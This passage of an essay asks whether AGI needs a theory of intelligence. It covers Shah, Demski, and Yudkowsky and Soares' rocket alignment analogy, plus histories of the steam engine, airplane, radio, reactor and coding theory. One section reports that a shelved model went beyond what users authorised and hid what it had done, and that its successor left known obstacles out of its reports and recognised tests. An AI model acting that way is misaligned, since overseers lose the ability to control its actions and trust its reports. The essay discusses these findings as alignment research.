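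Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, accepted that rationality is probably more like fitness than momentum. But he didn't think this was a reason to give up on theory, because fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which is well worth having.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a share p of a population carries variant A, and the rest carry variant B. Carriers of A leave w_A offspring each on average, and carriers of B leave w_B. In the next generation, A's share is

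p × w_A / (p × w_A + (1 − p) × w_B)

If half the population carries A, and w_A is 1.1 while w_B is 1, the share rises to about 52.4 percent after one generation and 99.2 percent after fifty. The formula doesn't explain why A's carriers leave more offspring, which may depend on many details. Biologists have to measure the difference in the field, but once they have the number, the theory predicts how A's share will change, and they can build on it. Demski's example is kin selection, which explains why animals sometimes help relatives at a cost to themselves.

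Demski thinks a theory of rationality could be valuable in the same way, mostly for making machines safe, since he suspects people could build capable ones without it. But his comparison weakens the original argument, because a theory like this takes the hard part as an input. Somebody could know the formula above for natural selection and still have no idea how to make a fitter beetle.

### Whether others could build on it

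Rohin Shah suggested asking whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build further layers of abstraction on it, which is a more practical test than asking whether rationality is "real".

His main example is computers. Someone who writes "x + y" in the programming language Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code underneath, and other programmers can build on that program without thinking about the addition. A search engine sits on top of many such layers, and nobody could explain it by talking only about logic gates. Programmers can build in layers because each layer almost always does what the layer above it needs. In a system with ten layers, where any failure breaks the whole, the system works about 99 percent of the time if each layer works 99.9 percent of the time, but only about 35 percent of the time if each layer works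 90 percent of the time.

Shah thought that less precise theories could still help with things directly above them. For example, evolution explains that overusing antibiotics makes them less effective because resistant bacteria survive. But he doubted that people could build a second or third layer on such a theory. Another participant disagreed, arguing that people have built companies and governments on rough theories of management and liberty. Shah replied that these were only one layer above the theory. The same participant noted that engineers can design upper layers to tolerate faults below, as a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail. This is a fair objection, but engineers need to know roughly how often the parts fail, and nobody has such figures for theories of rationality.

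Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would pass his test. When he said that a true understanding of rationality might lead directly to an AGI design, he was describing what would follow if realism were correct. He could therefore accept something close to premise 1 and still think that nobody will ever find the equations it mentions.

Deep learning is a partial test case. Engineers routinely build software on top of trained networks. They have little theory to predict what a network will do, so they rely on testing. This shows that people can build layers on something they don't understand. But the layers are less reliable than those of ordinary software, because a network that passed every test may still fail on a new kind of input.

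### If there are no equations

If Ngo's original view was right and intelligence has no compact theory, the argument's conclusion would be true because the equations don't exist, not because they are still undiscovered, as the argument suggests. Someone who hears that "nobody knows the equations" will probably imagine an undiscovered formula and expect an AGI soon after its discovery. Waiting for that discovery would be a mistake, because nobody would ever make it.

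We can't infer from the lack of an AGI whether intelligence has a short theory. Engineers may have no AGI because nobody has found the theory, or because there is no short theory and they haven't finished assembling or training the thousands of mechanisms they need. Our poor understanding of human thinking doesn't settle the question either. Psychology may have a short theory that nobody has discovered yet, as physics did before Newton, or it may be more like anatomy, where people learn about one organ at a time.

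The lack of a compact theory wouldn't rule out AGI, since training might produce a general intelligence that nobody can summarise. A theory of design could also exist but be very long, like everything a large hospital's staff know about medicine. A company might use such a theory to build an AGI even though no single employee understood all of it. Premise 1 could be true of that body of knowledge, but few people would call it "the equations of general intelligence".

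## The view that theory is needed to trust a machine, not to build it

If training can produce a general intelligence that nobody can summarise, its makers may not know beforehand what it will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, want a theory mainly for this reason. They accept that a company might build an AGI by trial and error, a point also made on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book. But they doubt that anyone who built one this way could get it to pursue the intended goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem.

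Someone who holds this view can agree that nobody knows the equations of general intelligence and still not feel reassured, because people might build an AGI without them.

### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky explained the view in 2018 with a fictional dialogue set in a world where people have airplanes and hope to build rockets, but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and steering as necessary. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, thinks the craft would miss. Alfonso then suggests aiming at where the Moon will be when the craft arrives. Beth doesn't think that would work either, but she can't tell him what would, because nobody in her world knows how things move in space.

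Beth studies the simpler problem of how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannon problem easy. She concludes that since nobody can solve it, nobody is ready to plot the course. Her reasoning has the same form as the original argument about AGI, except that its conclusion is about aiming a machine rather than building one.

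The cannon stands for the simplified problems MIRI was studying. One was how a machine that designs its own successor could be sure the successor would behave as intended. Another was how to describe good reasoning by a machine that hasn't had time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Standard theories of rational choice assume that a reasoner already knows all of those consequences.

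Soares (2016) told an earlier version of this story in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, imagining people who learned to fly before they understood calculus or celestial mechanics. With enough persistence and money, they might get into space after many years of trial and error, but they still wouldn't know how to steer to a chosen place. Keeping the rocket from exploding, working out its route, and deciding where on the Moon to land are separate jobs.

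Soares also proposed a test for the AI version. Suppose you had an extremely powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and a lot of money. Could you program it to reliably make as much diamond as possible? He thought anyone who could do this would have finished a large share of the work on alignment, because they would know how to direct a powerful machine toward a chosen goal.

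### Newton's cannonball

Beth's question has an answer, which Newton illustrated by imagining a cannon on top of a very high mountain. Anything that moves in a circle of radius r at speed v accelerates towards the centre at a rate of v²/r. For a ball that circles the Earth just above the ground, gravity provides this acceleration, g. So v²/r = g, and

v = √(g × r)

With g at 9.81 metres per second squared and r at 6,371 kilometres, v comes to about 7.9 kilometres per second.

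You can also see this without the formula. A ball fired level falls 4.9 metres in the first second. Over 7.9 kilometres, the Earth's surface also curves 4.9 metres below a level line. A ball that covers this distance in a second is therefore as far above the ground at the end as it was at the start, and the same happens in every later second.

Now suppose a gunner who knows none of this puts a cannon 4.9 metres above a plain. Without air resistance, a level shot at 200 metres per second lands after one second, 200 metres away, and one at 400 metres per second also lands after one second, 400 metres away. The gunner concludes that every level shot lands after one second, whatever its speed. Over 400 metres the Earth curves by little more than a centimetre, which nobody would notice on real ground. So the rule works for every cannon the gunner owns, and the results give the gunner no reason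 to suspect that a ball going about twenty times as fast would never land.

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI developers are in the gunner's position, and that what they learn from testing today's systems will not hold for much more capable ones. How worrying this is depends partly on how quickly the systems improve. A careful gunner who built slightly more powerful cannons each year would notice that shots fired at 2 kilometres per second stayed up about 3 percent longer than the rule predicted, and would realise that the rule was flawed.

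### Building blindly

Demski, who defended theories of rationality by comparing them with the theory of fitness, thought people might well make AI systems more capable "blindly", by adding computing power and enough tricks. He thought this approach might also stall, but that either way people would need a better understanding to align a system with high confidence.

Here he had in mind computer security, where a good argument that a system is safe depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely. If five assumptions are each 99 percent likely, the chance that they all hold is at least 95 percent. Nobody has to predict what an attacker will try, and he likewise didn't mean predicting everything the system will do.

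Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people build, and that a rough theory of rationality would be too remote from any real network to justify much confidence in those assumptions. Demski didn't have a complete answer. He was pessimistic about developing the theory in time, but worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about managing without it.

Soares went further in 2023, when he wrote that "AI used to be a science". He said that earlier researchers tried to develop a theory of cognition and failed, and that most of their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand minds. He made an exception for interpretability researchers, who look inside trained networks to find out how they work.

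Several readers thought he had this backwards. The early theorists had no thinking machines to study, and one reader suspected that their theories succeeded or failed mostly on the status of whoever proposed them. Researchers now have systems they can open up, alter and measure. Another reader compared his view to claiming that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes.

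A defender of Soares answered that aircraft designers understood flight far better than anyone understands language models. He compared machine learning to ancient cookery and medicine, where people knew some things that worked but had little idea why. He said nobody had predicted the specific abilities of new models. As an example of real understanding, he cited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who figured out how a small network did modular arithmetic, the kind used to add hours on a clock. Nobody has explained a whole language model in that much detail.

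The readers are right that working systems gave the science something to study, and LeCun would say this is the usual order. Soares is probably right that most of the effort goes into making the systems work. That would matter less if people could take their time, as they did with steam engines, and if the worst result were that researchers had trouble learning from one another, as Rahimi complained. But Soares thinks a powerful AI whose makers don't understand it could destroy everything people value before anyone works out the theory.

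Soares also thinks theory can help builders. In 2016 he wrote that designing a working rocket without calculus would be enormously difficult. By 2023 this help had become one of his main worries. He expected anyone who understood how a network works to notice its inefficiencies and fix them, so the same understanding would make AI more capable, probably before it made AI safe. This comes close to premise 1, since it implies that someone who knew the equations could build a better machine. But if Soares is right, they might have a working AGI before they knew how to direct it.

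### Where the analogy breaks down

The rocket story illustrates the view but isn't evidence for it. Alfonso seems foolish because we already know Newton's laws. If Ngo's original doubts were right and intelligence is more like fitness than momentum, there are no such laws of intelligence to find. Someone could write an equally convincing dialogue for the opposite view, about a doctor who refuses to prescribe anything until there is a mathematical theory of the human body.

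Shah said that the way to learn how antidepressants work is to study what happens when an animal takes one, not to develop a better theory of reproductive fitness. He doubted that people could build many layers of ideas on an imprecise theory, but he thought safety research might need only the first layer, as long as its concepts were about existing AI systems. For example, nobody has an equation for whether an assistant has exceeded its instructions, but people can still recognise many cases, count them, and train the next model to do it less often.

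Much of *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* is about fuel. Chemists had to find fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket and stable enough not to blow it up. Theory helped guide the search, but they still had to experiment, and one candidate ingredient, tetranitromethane, tended to explode and blow off fingers. Engineers also needed materials for parts that would face temperatures from about −155°C to 1,650°C.

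This is a good objection to the claim that a theory of motion is enough to reach the Moon, and it counts against premise 1 for the same reason. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose character Beth is glad that other people are working on aerodynamics. She says only that no one can learn from that work where to point the rocket. The essay itself concludes that theoretical and engineering work on alignment are both reasonable.

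A more important difference is that engineers can usually lose a rocket and try again. One reader claimed that a craft already in orbit can get to the Moon by heading towards it as it rises over the horizon. If so, people with plenty of rockets might discover this rule by luck. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't allow a second attempt, but the dialogue contains no argument for this, as several readers complained. Another reader was more hopeful, because astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after a lot of trial and error on easier problems.

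Soares gives the example of Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You might first make him pretend dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the real job, so his good behaviour doesn't show what he would do with an army.

A theory could tell you more about Bob, but Soares admits that it could be wrong too. Newton's mechanics passed a great many tests and still fails at very high speeds. It also leaves out effects that make clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day compared with clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so a satellite navigation system designed with Newton's laws alone would soon be off by kilometres. If the first attempt has to succeed, even a very good theory might not be enough reason to trust the machine.

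### A model that failed its tests

Testing can reveal untrustworthy behaviour without such a theory, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it didn't always disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

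According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complicated tasks. Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. That makes sense, since being refused permission is also an obstacle. But OpenAI still had to investigate what caused the problem.

Testing let OpenAI find a fault and keep the model from the public without a theory of intelligence. This supports Shah's view that imprecise concepts can be useful. But the company had already planned a launch, so it apparently hadn't predicted that this model would be worse at staying within limits. It learned this by building and testing the model.

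On November 17, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

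To see why that last finding matters, suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without once exceeding its authority. If its true rate of exceeding its authority were 0.3 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at 0.2 percent, a model that handles a million tasks a day would exceed its authority 2,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, as Bob would, another million tests of the same kind won't reveal the true rate.

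thezvi argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but a model could recognise a test and behave no differently. Developers can also make their tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. This is a bit like firing the cannon at speeds closer to the one you plan to use, and it could improve predictions even if nobody knows why the model behaves as it does.

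OpenAI also wants stronger evidence before it releases a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a November 18 company post, OpenAI's "safety cases" require such evidence about alignment throughout training. A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is similar to what Demski wanted. But if the argument assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, the tests alone can't establish that. Developers would need to monitor the model in use, or understand enough of what happens inside the network to know why it behaved well.

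## What the history of technology says about theory and invention

Yudkowsky's rocket builders are fictional, but real engineers have often built devices that nobody could explain, and correct theories have often existed for decades before anyone used them to build a device. A theory therefore isn't always necessary for an invention, or sufficient for one, so we can't appeal to a general law of technology to show that AGI requires a theory or that a theory would be enough to build it. The historical cases are still useful because they show what else the builders needed.

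The table pairs each device with a theory that people often name alongside it. Some of the pairings are open to argument.

| Technology | Theory | Working device | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1824 to about 1850 (thermodynamics) | 1712 | Theory at least 112 years later |
| Airplane | 1918 (lift of a wing with tips) | 1903 | Theory 15 years later |
| Radio | 1865 (electromagnetic waves) | 1895 | Device 30 years later |
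| Stored-program computer | 1936 (universal machines) | 1948 | Device 12 years later |
| Nuclear reactor | 1939 (fission) | 1942 | Device 3 years later |
| Error-correcting codes near the best possible | 1948 (channel capacity) | 1993 | Device 45 years later |
| Fusion power station | 1939 (fusion in stars) | None by 2026 | At least 87 years |

### Steam engines and the weight of the air

LeCun lists the steam engine among the devices that came before their theory, and he is right if the theory in question is thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had an engine pumping water near Birmingham in 1712. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed it into the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

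But Newcomen's engine depended on earlier science. Steam from a boiler filled an upright cylinder under a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, which left a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the atmosphere, rather than of the steam, pushed the piston down. The piston pulled on one end of a pivoted beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod.

The first engine's cylinder was 53 centimetres across, so the piston had an area of about 2,200 square centimetres. The atmosphere presses on each square centimetre with a force of about 10 newtons, but the vacuum was about half complete, so the net force was about 5 newtons per square centimetre. That gives roughly 11,000 newtons over the whole piston, enough to lift 1.1 tonnes. Anyone who knew the pressure of the air could have worked this out without knowing what heat was.

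Air pressure was unknown until the 17th century, when Evangelista Torricelli and Blaise Pascal established that it exists. Otto von Guericke, Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin then tried to use it to do work. Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, calls their ideas "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, adds that the idea of a vacuum contradicted common sense everywhere. He thinks this is why equally gifted inventors elsewhere, such as the official who built a huge water clock in 11th-century China, never made such an engine.

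Papin had published a design with a cylinder, a piston and condensing steam in 1690, but it was unworkable. He wanted to boil the water inside the cylinder, over a fire. Newcomen added a separate boiler, automatic valves and the jet of cold water. The jet raised the speed from 3 or 4 strokes a minute to 12 or 14. According to one contemporary, Newcomen worked on the engine for ten years and discovered the jet by accident, when water leaked into a cylinder and the sudden vacuum drove the piston through the bottom.

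Ferguson and Cohen may overstate how much Newcomen needed the science. No record shows what he had read. Ferguson assumes he knew Papin's published work, which is plausible because the designs are so similar. But a Swedish engineer who knew the engine well thought it came from "ignorant folk", and somebody might have arrived at the design by tinkering with steam and pistons. Cohen himself mentions that medieval organ builders used overtones more than a century before anyone identified them. Still, the steam engine is a much better example of building with an incomplete theory than of building with no theory at all.

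Other 17th-century attempts to apply science failed in practice, as Papin's did. Cohen lists schemes to regulate rivers, make the deaf hear and produce artificial manure. Thomas Savery's steam pump, patented in 1698, failed in the mines for a different reason. It needed steam at several times atmospheric pressure, and metalworkers couldn't make vessels strong enough to hold it.

Carnot's theory became useful later. In its modern form, it says that an engine can turn at most this share of its heat into work:

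1 − (temperature of the cold side) / (temperature of the hot side)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and cools it to 30°C (303 kelvin) could reach about 19 percent. Newcomen's engines managed around 1 percent. James Watt had already narrowed the gap by 1769, without Carnot's help, by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder stayed hot. But Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory in the 1890s when he designed the engine named after him. He had to give up his original cycle along the way, and he still ended up with an engine far more efficient than any steam engine of the time.

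### Airplanes, and what the Wrights didn't know

Wilbur and Orville Wright had a formula for lift, which Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* gives as

L = C × K × S × V²

L is the lift, S is the area of the wing and V is its speed through the air. C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and the Wrights took it from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. K converts speed into air pressure, and they took it from work by the 18th-century engineer John Smeaton. The values of C and K both came from measurements, and the formula doesn't explain why a wing produces lift.

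The gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than the formula predicted. With lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour, the accepted value of K was 0.005, but the true value is about 0.0033. The 1901 glider had 290 square feet of wing and weighed about 240 pounds with its pilot. If C is 0.5 and the speed is 20 miles per hour, the formula gives 290 pounds of lift with the accepted value, which is enough to fly, but only 191 pounds with the true value.

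According to NASA, the Wrights built a wind tunnel and tested wings in it from September to December 1901, which gave them the world's most detailed data for designing wings. They used the results for their 1902 glider and for the propellers of the airplane they flew in December 1903. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, says they also concluded that Lilienthal's tables were very good and that the error was in K, the pressure coefficient in the lift equation. A better theory of lift wouldn't have fixed that error, because they needed the correct value of K, which they measured.

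In another case, a mistaken theory made things worse. The lift on a wing acts as if it were concentrated at one point, the center of pressure. Earlier researchers believed that this point moves backwards as the nose rises, which would push the nose down again. Wilbur therefore planned to respond to a rising nose by raising it further. On a curved wing in normal flight, the point moves forwards and the lift pushes the nose up, so his correction added to the rise. Culick thinks this is why the glider stalled twice on July 27, 1901. The brothers found the error within days by flying the glider as a kite and measuring the forces.

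The Wright brothers never wrote down equations for how an aircraft rotates, so they couldn't work out what would make theirs stable. In 1904 they tried to stop it from pitching up and down by moving the engine back, which was the wrong direction. They discovered the mistake on the next flight, and afterwards carried up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front. George Bryan and W. E. Williams published a correct analysis of stability at about that time, but the people building aircraft hadn't heard of it.

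LeCun's claim that the airplane came before aerodynamics is therefore half right. Culick says inventors had long known the basic facts about lift and drag. But they lacked a mathematical theory that predicted lift from the shape of a wing, and the Wrights flew without one. Shipbuilders had even less theory to work with. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* points out that people improved ships for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid flow.

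### From airplanes to birds

Premise 2 of the original argument is that the equations of intelligence would also explain people. Flight is a loose precedent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that the development of airplanes helped motivate aerodynamic theory, which then helped people understand how birds fly. They hope a theory of artificial networks will similarly help people understand brains.

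*A Quasi-Steady Lifting Line Theory for Insect-Like Hovering Flight* credits the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl with the first satisfactory mathematical treatment of a wing of limited length. Such a wing leaves a trail of swirling air behind it, which changes the direction of the air the wing meets and reduces its lift. For an elliptical wing held still, the effective angle between the wing and the air is

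(angle of the wing) × A / (A + 2)

where A is the square of the wingspan divided by the total wing area. If A is 6, the wing gets 75 percent of the lift it would have if it went on forever. If A is 16, it gets 89 percent. The formula is the same whether the wing is made of aluminium or feathers, and it helps to explain why both gliders and albatrosses have long, narrow wings.

*Forward flight of birds revisited. Part 1* (Iosilevskii, 2014) extends Prandtl's theory to flapping wings. When a bird beats its wings down, the tips move fastest, so the air meets them at a steeper angle than it does near the shoulders. A bird can reduce this difference by twisting its wings. In the model, twist affects performance more than anything else. Twisting makes fast flight more efficient and lets the bird fly more slowly without stalling.

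Iosilevskii checked the formulas against computer simulations rather than live birds, and the formulas apply only to bats and fairly large birds. Insects fly differently, with air that separates from the wing. *Numerical assessment of wake-based estimation of instantaneous lift in flapping flight* describes flapping flight as still not perfectly understood. It mentions the bar-tailed godwit, which can fly 11,000 kilometres without stopping or feeding. Aerodynamic theory, which people developed for machines, explains part of how the godwit stays up, because aircraft have to solve the same problem. It doesn't explain how the bird finds its way, and biologists still have to work that out.

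Ideas also went from birds to airplanes. According to *Lessons from natural flight for aviation*, birds inspired Lilienthal, and Wilbur Wright implied that he got his steering method from watching buzzards twist their wing tips, though the brothers disagreed about this. If the method did come from buzzards, the Wrights copied it decades before anyone could calculate how a buzzard's wings worked.

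### Radio, computers and reactors

LeCun also says that radio came before information theory and the computer came before computer science. Both are true, but he leaves out the theory that came before each device.

James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865. He used laboratory measurements of electricity and magnetism to calculate that such waves would travel at about 311,000 kilometres per second. He compared this with two measurements of the speed of light, about 315,000 and 298,000, and concluded that light was an electromagnetic wave. His equations also allowed for waves of other lengths. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected some of these other waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending signals with them by 1895.

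In this case the builders lacked a way to make radio waves and a receiver sensitive enough to detect them far away. Hertz knew from the theory what to look for. Without the theory, people could come across radio waves and not recognise them. In 1879 the inventor David Hughes noticed that electric sparks made a device click hundreds of metres away. When he showed this to members of the Royal Society, they told him it was induction, a short-range effect they already understood, and he didn't publish the finding.

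Because radio waves travel in straight lines, many physicists expected the curve of the Earth to stop them from crossing the Atlantic. Marconi tried anyway, and in 1901 he reported receiving a signal. A layer of the upper atmosphere turned out to reflect radio waves, which you can't learn from Maxwell's equations alone.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in logic. To make the idea of a mechanical procedure exact, he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other, given a description of that machine on its tape. A modern computer likewise keeps its program in the same memory as its data. The first electronic machine to do this ran its first program in Manchester in June 1948. Its builders had needed a fast, cheap memory, so they made one that stored 1,024 bits as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube.

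It isn't clear that the engineers who built the first computers needed Turing's theory. Historians disagree about how much it influenced the design that John von Neumann circulated in 1945. Charles Babbage had designed a programmable mechanical computer a century earlier, and Konrad Zuse had a simpler programmable machine working in Berlin in 1941. Turing proved that one machine could do the job of any computing machine, but an engineer might have discovered this by building one and finding more and more uses for it.

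The nuclear reactor is the best example of a device that needed a theory. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained what had happened early in 1939. Each split nucleus releases neutrons, which can split others. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, then after n generations one neutron has become

kⁿ

If k is 0.99, almost no neutrons are left after 1,000 generations. If k is 1.01, each starting neutron has become about 21,000. A pile of uranium and graphite with k slightly below 1 therefore can't sustain a chain reaction. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked more than 40,000 graphite blocks in a squash court in Chicago. Nobody would do that without a reason to expect that the last few blocks would make the reaction self-sustaining.

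Fermi's team couldn't calculate from theory alone whether a pile would sustain a chain reaction. They had to measure how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and they built about 30 smaller piles to do so. German physicists measured graphite too, but impurities in their samples absorbed so many neutrons that they decided graphite wouldn't work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They had the same theory as Fermi's team but the wrong value for graphite's neutron absorption.

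Nuclear reactors, like intelligence, can arise without a theory. About two billion years ago, groundwater seeped into a rich uranium deposit in what is now Gabon and started a chain reaction, which continued on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The right conditions had a whole planet and a very long time in which to occur by chance, whereas engineers had to build their reactor in a squash court during a war.

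### Known laws without a machine

Fusion theory has gone much longer without leading to a working power station. Hans Bethe worked out in 1939 how stars get their energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, and in the 1950s John Lawson calculated what a power station would have to achieve. With the easiest fuel at the best temperature, about 300 million degrees, the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre times the number of seconds they keep their heat must exceed about 1.5 × 10²⁰. A gas with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a tiny fraction of the density of air, must hold its heat for more than about 1.5 seconds.

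Engineers have known this target for about 70 years, but turbulence carries heat out of the gas faster than simple theories predict, and the walls have to survive years of bombardment by neutrons. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had used roughly 300 megajoules of electricity. No power station runs on fusion, though hydrogen bombs use it, and the Americans tested one in 1952. The theory of fusion therefore led to a working machine in 13 years, but not to a power station, so whether a theory is sufficient depends on what you want to build with it.

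Claude Shannon's theory of communication is closer to the case of AIXI. Suppose a noisy line flips 11 percent of the bits you send. You could send each bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote, but about 3.4 percent of the results would still be wrong, and you would be sending at a third of the speed. More repetition reduces the errors and slows you down further. In 1948 Shannon proved that you don't have to accept this trade-off. If a line flips each bit with probability p, its capacity is

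C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.11, this comes to one half. You can therefore make errors as rare as you like at any rate below half a message bit per bit sent.

In his proof, Shannon chooses a code at random, assigning each possible message its own long, random string of bits. If the strings are long enough and the transmission rate is below the channel's capacity, noise will hardly ever make one string look like another, so the average random code makes very few errors. The codes can't all be worse than average, so at least one good code exists. Like Nash's proof about Hex, Shannon's proves that something exists without producing it.

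Most long random codes are good, so one is easy to find. But a receiver would have to compare the signal it received with every string in the code. If each string is 1,000 bits long and carries 400 bits of message, the code has 2⁴⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹²⁰. Engineers lacked a code with enough structure for a real machine to decode.

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented the turbo code in 1993. It encodes the message twice, with the bits in a different order the second time. Two simple decoders each estimate the message and pass their estimates back and forth until the estimates settle. The code needed only about 17 percent more signal power than Shannon's minimum. Robert Gallager had invented codes that also come close to this limit in the early 1960s, but decoding them took more computing power than was practical at the time, and most researchers forgot them until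 the 1990s.

Shannon's theorem still helped engineers by giving them a limit to aim for. They could tell how far any code was from it and when further work would bring little improvement. AIXI is a worse guide in this respect because nobody can calculate the ideal agent's score, or therefore how close a program comes to it.

Sometimes people know all the relevant laws and still can't use them. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were "completely known", and that the only difficulty was that applying them leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". The quantum state of a molecule depends on three coordinates for every electron, so for water, which has ten electrons, it depends on 30. Even with only ten values for each coordinate, a table of the state would need 10³⁰ entries.

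Dirac thought physicists should look for approximate methods of applying quantum mechanics, but it took decades for physicists and chemists to find good ones and for computers to become fast enough to run them. Chemists had already been making dyes, explosives and fertiliser without knowing the laws of quantum mechanics, and after those laws were discovered, they mostly went on testing one substance after another in the laboratory. If somebody found the equations of intelligence, AI engineers might likewise go on testing one design after another.

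### What such lists leave out

These cases are a poor sample because they are all famous. Histories of technology usually start from devices and look for the theory behind each, so they miss the theories that never led to one. Suppose that out of every 100 correct theories, 20 lead to a device within ten years, 20 take fifty years, and 60 never lead to one. A historian who starts from the devices will see 40 cases and find that half were quick, even though only one in five of the theories led to a device that quickly.

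LeCun's list has a similar problem, since it leaves out everyone who built without a theory and failed. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and inventors are still trying to build perpetual-motion machines. Counting them would make trial and error look much less reliable, though it might still be the only method available.

Whether theory or invention came first also depends on which theory is paired with the device. The steam engine came after the discovery of air pressure but before thermodynamics. Radio came after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism but before Shannon's theory of information. Most complicated devices have some theory before them and some after, so people can pick examples to show that either one usually comes first.

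### How much a missing machine tells us

The original argument is that nobody knows the equations, because nobody has built an AGI. These cases suggest that the lack of an AGI is evidence for this but not proof. Bayes' theorem can give a rough estimate of how strong the evidence is.

Suppose somebody published equations of general intelligence 25 years ago, and you can't tell from the mathematics whether they are right. You give them an even chance. If they are right, you think there is a 60 percent chance that nobody would have managed to build an AGI by now. If they are wrong, you put that chance at 95 percent, because somebody might have built one by trial and error. Nobody has built one, so the probability that the equations are right becomes

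(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

Your confidence falls from 50 percent to about 39 percent. The original argument's conclusion is certain only because premise 1 replaces the 60 percent with zero.

The 60 percent is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. One way to choose it is to guess how long engineers take on average to turn a correct theory into a machine. If the chance of success is the same every year and the average delay is D years, the chance of still having no machine after 25 years is e^(−25/D).

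| Average delay | Chance of no machine after 25 years, if the equations are right | Confidence in the equations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8% | 8% |
| 25 years | 37% | 28% |
| 50 years | 61% | 39% |
| 100 years | 78% | 45% |

The argument should therefore be fairly convincing to someone who expects engineers to move fast, but hardly change the mind of someone who expects the work to take a century.

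The table of dates shows how selection bias affects the answer, though it can't settle who is right. Radio, the computer, the reactor and the good codes took 30, 12, 3 and 45 years, an average of 22.5, and a delay that long would lower your confidence to about 26 percent. But that average leaves out fusion, which has gone 87 years without success. If the chance of success is the same every year, the right estimate of the average delay is the total years of waiting divided by the number of successes. That is 177 / 4, or about 44 years, and your confidence would fall only to about 37 percent. Adding one failure nearly doubles the estimated delay, and nobody knows how many other failures belong on the list.

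A theory of design should lead to a machine fairly quickly. If you think a correct one would have had only a 10 percent chance of going unused for 25 years, the same calculation leaves you about 10 percent confident that somebody has one. A theory of the ideal might never lead to a machine, so the lack of a machine is hardly evidence against it. Mathematicians can check the theorems about AIXI without anybody building it.

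## How much theory today's AI systems needed, and how much now explains them

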